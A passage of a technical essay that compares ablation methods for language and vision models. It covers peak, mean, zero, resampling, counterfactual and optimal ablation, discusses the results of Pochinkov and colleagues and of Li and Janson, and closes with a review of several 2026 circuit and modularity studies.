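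Several of peak ablation's ten wins are narrow. Its range is separate from those of both mean and zero ablation in only four. Three of those are in Mistral, and the fourth is OPT's loss at 50%, where the ranges are 0.01 apart. Pochinkov and colleagues don't say whether their ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors. Overlap is also a crude test if each seed selects the same neurons for every rule, as their description suggests. The difference between the rules within each seed would then be a better test, but they don't report it.

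The 16 combinations are not independent tests either, because accuracy and loss come from the same runs, and the 90% results come from continuing the runs that gave the 50% results. In effect there are four models with three selections of neurons each.

### ViT and RoBERTa near the floor

At 90%, every rule leaves ViT with a higher loss than uniform guessing. Its accuracy is between 0.17% and 0.50%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The ranking of the rules is not meaningful at this level.

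ViT collapses because it computes its answer from one extra position that starts out the same for every picture. Only attention can bring information from the patches to that position, so if every attention neuron were set to a constant, ViT would give the same answer for every picture. Ablating 90% of these neurons brings it close to that state.

The 50% results for ViT are informative, but they show no advantage for any constant. Peak ablation is 0.93 points less accurate than the other two, a difference of about nine images, and the spreads between seeds are several times larger. Pochinkov and colleagues call these differences statistically insignificant and find that almost all the variation comes from which neurons the seed selects. The results may be so close because most of ViT's attention neurons have symmetric distributions around zero, which would make the three constants nearly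 the same. This is a guess, since they don't report the distributions for ViT.

For RoBERTa at 90%, all the rules again have losses above uniform guessing, but zero seems to do better on accuracy, at 11.20% against 6.37% for peak. How RoBERTa is tested affects what these accuracies mean. In their pruning work, Pochinkov and Schoots picked 15% of the tokens in a text and scored the model only on those. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask and 10% with random tokens, and left 10% unchanged. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the task as "token unmasking and de-randomization", so they probably used the same procedure.

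A model that only repeated its input tokens would score 10% on this test, because it would be right about every unchanged token. Zero and mean ablation score close to that, at 11.20% and 10.46%. With attention almost gone, a masked position has little information about the missing word, but an unchanged token is still present in its own residual stream. Zero ablation's better score may therefore show only that the model can still copy its input.

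Peak ablation seems to damage even the copying. One possible reason is the shift in a layer's average output described earlier, which mean ablation avoids. The original peaks may also be poor replacements by this stage, since ablating the early layers changes what the later layers receive. Pochinkov and colleagues don't mention recomputing the peaks as ablation proceeds. But the same problem affects the means, which still worked better as replacements.

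RoBERTa's losses need some caution even before ablation. The intact model is right 73% of the time but has a loss of 3.75, whereas OPT is right 55% of the time with a loss of 2.24. If RoBERTa were nearly certain of its correct answers, its loss on the wrong ones would have to average about 14, well above the loss from uniform guessing. Either the model is very confident when it's wrong, or the loss and the accuracy cover different sets of tokens. The comparison with uniform guessing is therefore less reliable for RoBERTa than for ViT.

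Pochinkov and colleagues write that beyond 75% ablation, resampling from random tokens gives RoBERTa the best loss and accuracy. At 90%, it does give the best loss, but its accuracy is 7.55%, lower than with zero or mean ablation. The accuracy claim could still be true at other steps beyond 75%.

At 90% ablation, the decoder models still predict tokens much better than uniform guessing under all three constants. But a model that knew only how common each token is would also beat uniform guessing, and a decoder with no working attention can still guess what usually follows the current token. The 90% results are therefore weak evidence of which constant best preserves the use of context, and the 50% results are better evidence.

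Peak ablation won none of the four combinations for ViT and RoBERTa at 90%. It won ten of the other twelve, and the remaining two were near-ties in ViT at 50%. The case for peak ablation in language models is therefore somewhat stronger than it looks from the raw count, though the gains over the mean are small.

### Random removals and chosen neurons

Researchers rarely ablate half of a model's attention neurons at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes the more common aim of measuring the importance of one component, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer. The rest of the model is then intact, so a small shift that would do harm on top of 65,000 others may have little effect. But the difference between the rules could be much larger for a single unusual neuron than the average over thousands of ordinary ones.

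An ablation method that does less damage also doesn't necessarily lead to a more accurate conclusion. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes an attempt to trace a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to one attention head. The feature seemed to respond to repeated patterns in text. Setting the head to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, while setting it to its mean raised the activity by 7%. The author had already half-written an account of the head as the feature's source when the second result came in. The two methods led to opposite conclusions about the same head, though the test covered only one layer of one model.

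Pochinkov and colleagues measured how much performance remained after ablation, but did not test whether peak ablation is better at identifying the neurons responsible for a behaviour. Their measure is closer to the goal of pruning, which is to keep a model working. But people usually choose which neurons to prune, and the best constant for neurons with low scores may differ from the best one for a random half.

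### Why resampling did so badly

At 50%, resampling did far more damage than any constant. Mistral's accuracy fell by 33 points under the best resampling variant, nearly three times the drop under zero ablation. OPT's accuracy fell by 25 points under the best variant, almost twice the drop under zero ablation.

None of the replacement activations came from ordinary data like the test data, so the experiment doesn't show how resampling from other Pile passages or other photographs would compare with using the peak.

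Unnatural inputs can't be the whole explanation, though. Generated text should look the most like ordinary text, and it is the best of the three variants in OPT at 50%. But it is the worst in RoBERTa and in Mistral, where its accuracy is 17.93% against 27.01% for random characters. A possible reason is that activations from readable text carry coherent information about the wrong passage, which may disrupt a model's predictions more than gibberish does. Pochinkov and colleagues write that random tokens do the least damage in the decoder models, which is true at 90%, but at 50% random tokens are never the best variant and give OPT its highest loss.

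Resampling from ordinary text would probably still do more damage than replacing activations with their mean, since it doubles the average squared change, as in the earlier ten-activation example. But the least damaging method isn't necessarily the best one for researchers who resample between two matched prompts, because they want to see how the model's answer changes when a component receives information from the other prompt.

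## Peak ablation beside optimal ablation and current practice

### Searching for the best constant

Peak ablation guesses the least harmful constant from a neuron's activations alone. One can also search for that constant directly, as Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson of Harvard University proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Their method, optimal ablation, sets a component to the constant $a^*$ that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss:

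$$a^* = \arg\min_a J(a), \qquad J(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output for input $x$, and $M(x; a)$ is its output when the component is fixed at $a$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's. The intact model's own loss is therefore zero, so $J(a)$ is also the increase in loss caused by the ablation, which Li and Janson call the loss gap.

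Pochinkov and colleagues scored their models against the correct answers instead. The two measures can disagree, because an ablation that improves a prediction still counts as damage in $J$. Li and Janson prefer to compare with the intact model partly because this requires fewer examples, since a full set of probabilities contains more information than one correct token.

No formula gives $a^*$. Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the constant a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of inputs. The model's weights stay fixed.

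### Deletion and spoofing

Like Pochinkov and colleagues, Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm from false information that the replacement value introduces. The value may make the model treat the input as a different input, or it may conflict with the rest of the model's activity, so that later layers receive combinations that did not occur in training. The "noise" in Pochinkov's working model corresponds to this conflict, but the working model does not account for a value that is normal but still misleading.

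Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If the component instead takes the value it has on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite.

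In the same example, suppose the first input makes up 60% of the data. The peak is then the component's value on the first input, so the peak-ablated classifier always gives the first answer with certainty. It is right 60% of the time and has an infinite loss on the rest. A constant that made the classifier assign probabilities of 60% and 40% to the two answers would have the same accuracy and an average loss of only 0.67. Peak ablation can therefore look good on accuracy and bad on loss if the component's most common value itself indicates a particular answer.

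An unusual value can also be harmless if later layers treat it like the original. Li and Janson add that almost any ablation takes a model outside its normal range, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. A neuron's peak is a common value for that neuron, but it may not fit the rest of the layer on a particular input. Distance from the peak is therefore at best a rough guide to spoofing.

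Optimal ablation doesn't always remove spoofing either. If every value of a component is strong evidence for some particular input, no constant is neutral, so even $J(a^*)$ includes some harm from false information.

### Why the best constant can't lose

Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage than $a^*$. For constants such as zero, the mean or the peak, this follows from the definition of $a^*$ as the constant with the lowest $J$. Their proof extends the result to random replacements, such as resampling.

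Let $R$ be a random replacement that is independent of the input $x$. Consider only the cases in which $R$ takes some particular value $a$. Because $R$ is independent of $x$, the inputs in these cases are an ordinary sample of the data, so the average loss on them is $J(a)$. The overall loss is the average of these losses over all the values that $R$ takes, and an average can't be lower than the smallest possible value:

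$$\mathbb{E}_{x,R}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; R),\, M(x)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_R\big[J(R)\big] \;\ge\; J(a^*)$$

For instance, if half of the random draws lead to a loss of 2 and half to a loss of 4, resampling has an average loss of 3, while always using a draw from the first half has a loss of 2. The proof covers all the resampling variants that Pochinkov and colleagues tried, since random characters are unrelated to the text being predicted. The proof shows only that some constant does at least as well as resampling, and that constant might not be zero, the mean or the peak.

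Peak ablation can therefore at best match optimal ablation on the same data and loss. It could still do better on accuracy or on new data, which the guarantee doesn't cover, or in practice if gradient descent stopped at a poor constant. The guarantee also holds only if both methods have the same freedom, so a single constant for all token positions could do worse than a set of means that varies with position.

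Peak ablation has the advantage of needing less computation than optimal ablation. One pass over the data gives a histogram for every neuron, and the peaks stay the same whichever neurons a researcher then ablates. In optimal ablation, the best constant for one neuron can depend on which others are ablated. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated half of Mistral's attention neurons at one step. Optimal ablation would have to train 65,536 constants together for that step, and retrain them for each new random selection of neurons. It would also need gradients, which take more computation than running the model.

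Peak ablation takes little compute because it ignores the rest of the model. Two neurons with the same activation histogram get the same peak value, even if they affect later layers quite differently.

Li and Janson also show that the mean is the best constant if the loss is the squared change in the model's output and that output depends linearly on the component, with a slope independent of the component's value. Real models are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice. The peak's advantage over the mean in Pochinkov's decoder models is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that the peak is close to the optimum.

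### The test on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared six replacement rules on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using the indirect object identification task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks one at a time.

Two of the rules use a counterfactual prompt, in which randomly chosen names replace the original ones. Counterfactual ablation gives the component the value it has on that prompt, and counterfactual mean ablation uses the average over many such prompts. Because most of the words stay the same, the replacement value fits well with the rest of the model's activity.

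| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the best constant does a third as much damage as the mean and a ninth as much as zero. All constants remove the same information, so at least two thirds of the damage from mean ablation is spoofing. Average damage across components is about a twelfth as large under optimal ablation as under mean ablation. The average gives more weight to components whose ablation does more damage, so the choice of constant matters most for the components that look most important.

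The rank correlations measure how closely each rule agrees with counterfactual ablation on which components matter most. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation perhaps the best of the older measures of deletion, and optimal ablation agrees with it most closely. This is good evidence for optimal ablation, but counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because its replacement value still depends on the original prompt, so it can leave some useful information in place.

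These figures are for whole heads and blocks. In this test, ablating a head replaces all 64 of its attention neurons with a vector that gradient descent optimizes as a whole, whereas peak ablation chooses a value for each neuron separately. Li and Janson also trained different constants for different token positions, on prompts that share a few templates. They did not ablate the first position under any rule, because it holds the same padding token in every text. Pochinkov and colleagues don't mention making this exception.

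Neither paper tests the other's method. Compared with mean ablation, peak ablation reduced the rise in loss by 15% to 19% in the decoder models with half their attention neurons ablated, while optimal ablation reduced it by two thirds for the median component of GPT-2 small. These results can't rank the two methods because the units, data and loss all differ. A direct comparison would start gradient descent from the peaks in one of Pochinkov's models and measure how much the loss on new text falls. That drop would be a lower bound on the spoofing that remains under peak ablation.

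### When less damage is the right aim

For compression, a lower loss is clearly better, and some pruning methods already train the constant that replaces a block's output. As Li and Janson describe, these methods multiply the output by a factor $\gamma$ and add a bias $\beta$, then push $\gamma$ towards zero during training. When $\gamma$ reaches zero, the output is the constant $\beta$, which was trained to keep the loss low. Peak ablation would be useful mainly to someone who wants to avoid this training.

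Less damage is also the right aim for measuring how much information a component carries, since any avoidable harm must be spoofing.

Li and Janson's experiment on circuits gives this argument some support. A circuit is a small part of a model that can do a task when everything else is ablated. Their version of GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components. With 1,000 left intact, the best circuits under optimal ablation had a loss gap 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Here they used a single constant per component for all positions after the first, so the advantage didn't depend on fitting each position separately.

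Earlier researchers traced a circuit for the same task by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of that size has a loss gap only 29% lower than the hand-traced one. Under the other methods, an automatic search finds even smaller circuits with gaps 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the older methods make a good circuit look bad. However, the trained constants might also compensate for something the hand-traced circuit lacks.

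They acknowledge a related objection among their limitations. A constant chosen for low loss may activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task, especially if several routes lead to the same answer. For example, it could turn on a backup head, making the ablated component seem unimportant even though the intact model relied on it.

Li and Janson reply that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a sufficiently complex task, because such redundancy would waste its computational capacity. This is plausible, but *The Hydra Effect* found considerable backup activity in a model trained without dropout, so their argument may not hold everywhere. Comparing the ablated model's outputs with the intact model's helps a little, because correcting the intact model's mistakes then doesn't improve the constant's score, but the ablated model could still produce the same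 output through a different mechanism.

This objection applies less to peak ablation. Its constant comes from the intact model's ordinary activity and isn't tuned to improve performance, so it would activate a backup route only by accident. This is a reason to use the peak even when the optimal constant gives a lower loss, though neither paper tests how often the problem occurs.

Other uses of ablation don't aim for low damage. Selective pruning is meant to damage one ability, so minimising average loss over all text is the wrong objective. Researchers who resample activations between matched prompts deliberately introduce a kind of spoofing.

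### What changes when researchers switch methods

Researchers still disagree about which replacement to use, and the choice can reverse a result. In the Gemma-2-2B case described earlier, zero and mean ablation led to opposite conclusions about the same head. In 2026 studies that covered more models and tasks, broad conclusions appeared less sensitive to the choice.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, set ablated neurons to zero. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that developers can use the scores to train it. They trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both, then ablated the 10% of feed-forward neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the models trained only on harmlessness lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks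 by 12 points. They also tried mean ablation but rejected it because its effects varied more between models.

Low variance is a weak reason to prefer a method, since a measurement can be consistent and still include a lot of spoofing. This is a real possibility here because Pochinkov and colleagues selected neurons using a score measured from zero, as in selective pruning, which favours the neurons that zero ablation moves furthest. Mean ablation is also not always less stable than zero ablation. When they ablated half of the attention neurons, accuracy varied more under mean ablation in Mistral and ViT, but more under zero ablation in OPT and RoBERTa.

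Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero an arbitrary value but use it for their main experiments, which they repeat with means. They select circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, that estimate each part's importance from gradients. They mainly test whether a circuit is specific to its task. To measure this, they take the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit and subtract the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

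| Parts in the circuit and selection method | Specificity gap under zero ablation, points | Specificity gap under mean ablation, points |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Feed-forward neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Feed-forward neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main finding under both zero and mean ablation is that circuits of neurons are specific to their tasks, while circuits of whole heads and blocks mostly are not. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlate at 0.97 for heads and blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. But some individual results change noticeably. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Li and Subramani found that ablating neuron circuits selected by RelP lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets of the same size. The difference was 49% of the model's original accuracy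 under zero ablation and 36% under mean ablation.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) preferred counterfactual ablation in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning to test whether tasks of the same kind rely on the same feed-forward neurons. For each task, they ablated the most important 0.1% of neurons and measured the effect on the other tasks. They repeated this using mean and zero ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks of the same kind, with the drop on tasks of different kinds in brackets.

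| Kind of task | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

The neurons matter more for tasks of their own kind under all three methods. The only comparison that isn't statistically significant is for social tasks under counterfactual ablation, where removing social neurons doesn't clearly do more damage than removing other neurons. The sizes of the effects vary much more between methods. Counterfactual ablation does between two and eight times as much damage as the other methods. Zero ablation does more damage than mean ablation for language and physical reasoning, but less for the other two kinds of task. The order of the tasks also changes, since formal reasoning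 is damaged more than language under mean ablation and less under zero ablation.

On GPT-2 small, counterfactual ablation did less damage on average than zero or mean ablation, the opposite of this result. The prompts probably explain the difference. Li and Janson swapped in random names, which mostly removes information about the correct name. Han and colleagues used prompts that have a different correct answer, and describe the resulting activations as "actively misleading". They also chose which neurons to ablate by estimating the effect of this same replacement, which favours neurons where the effect is large.

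Both repeat studies average over many neurons and tasks, which may be why their broad conclusions hold while the result for one head in Gemma-2-2B did not. Neither includes peak ablation in its comparison. Li and Subramani list the mean, resampling, optimal ablation and random noise as alternatives to zero. For the feed-forward neurons in these studies, peak ablation would probably give results close to zero ablation, because the activation functions keep many activations near zero. The two methods could differ more for attention heads.
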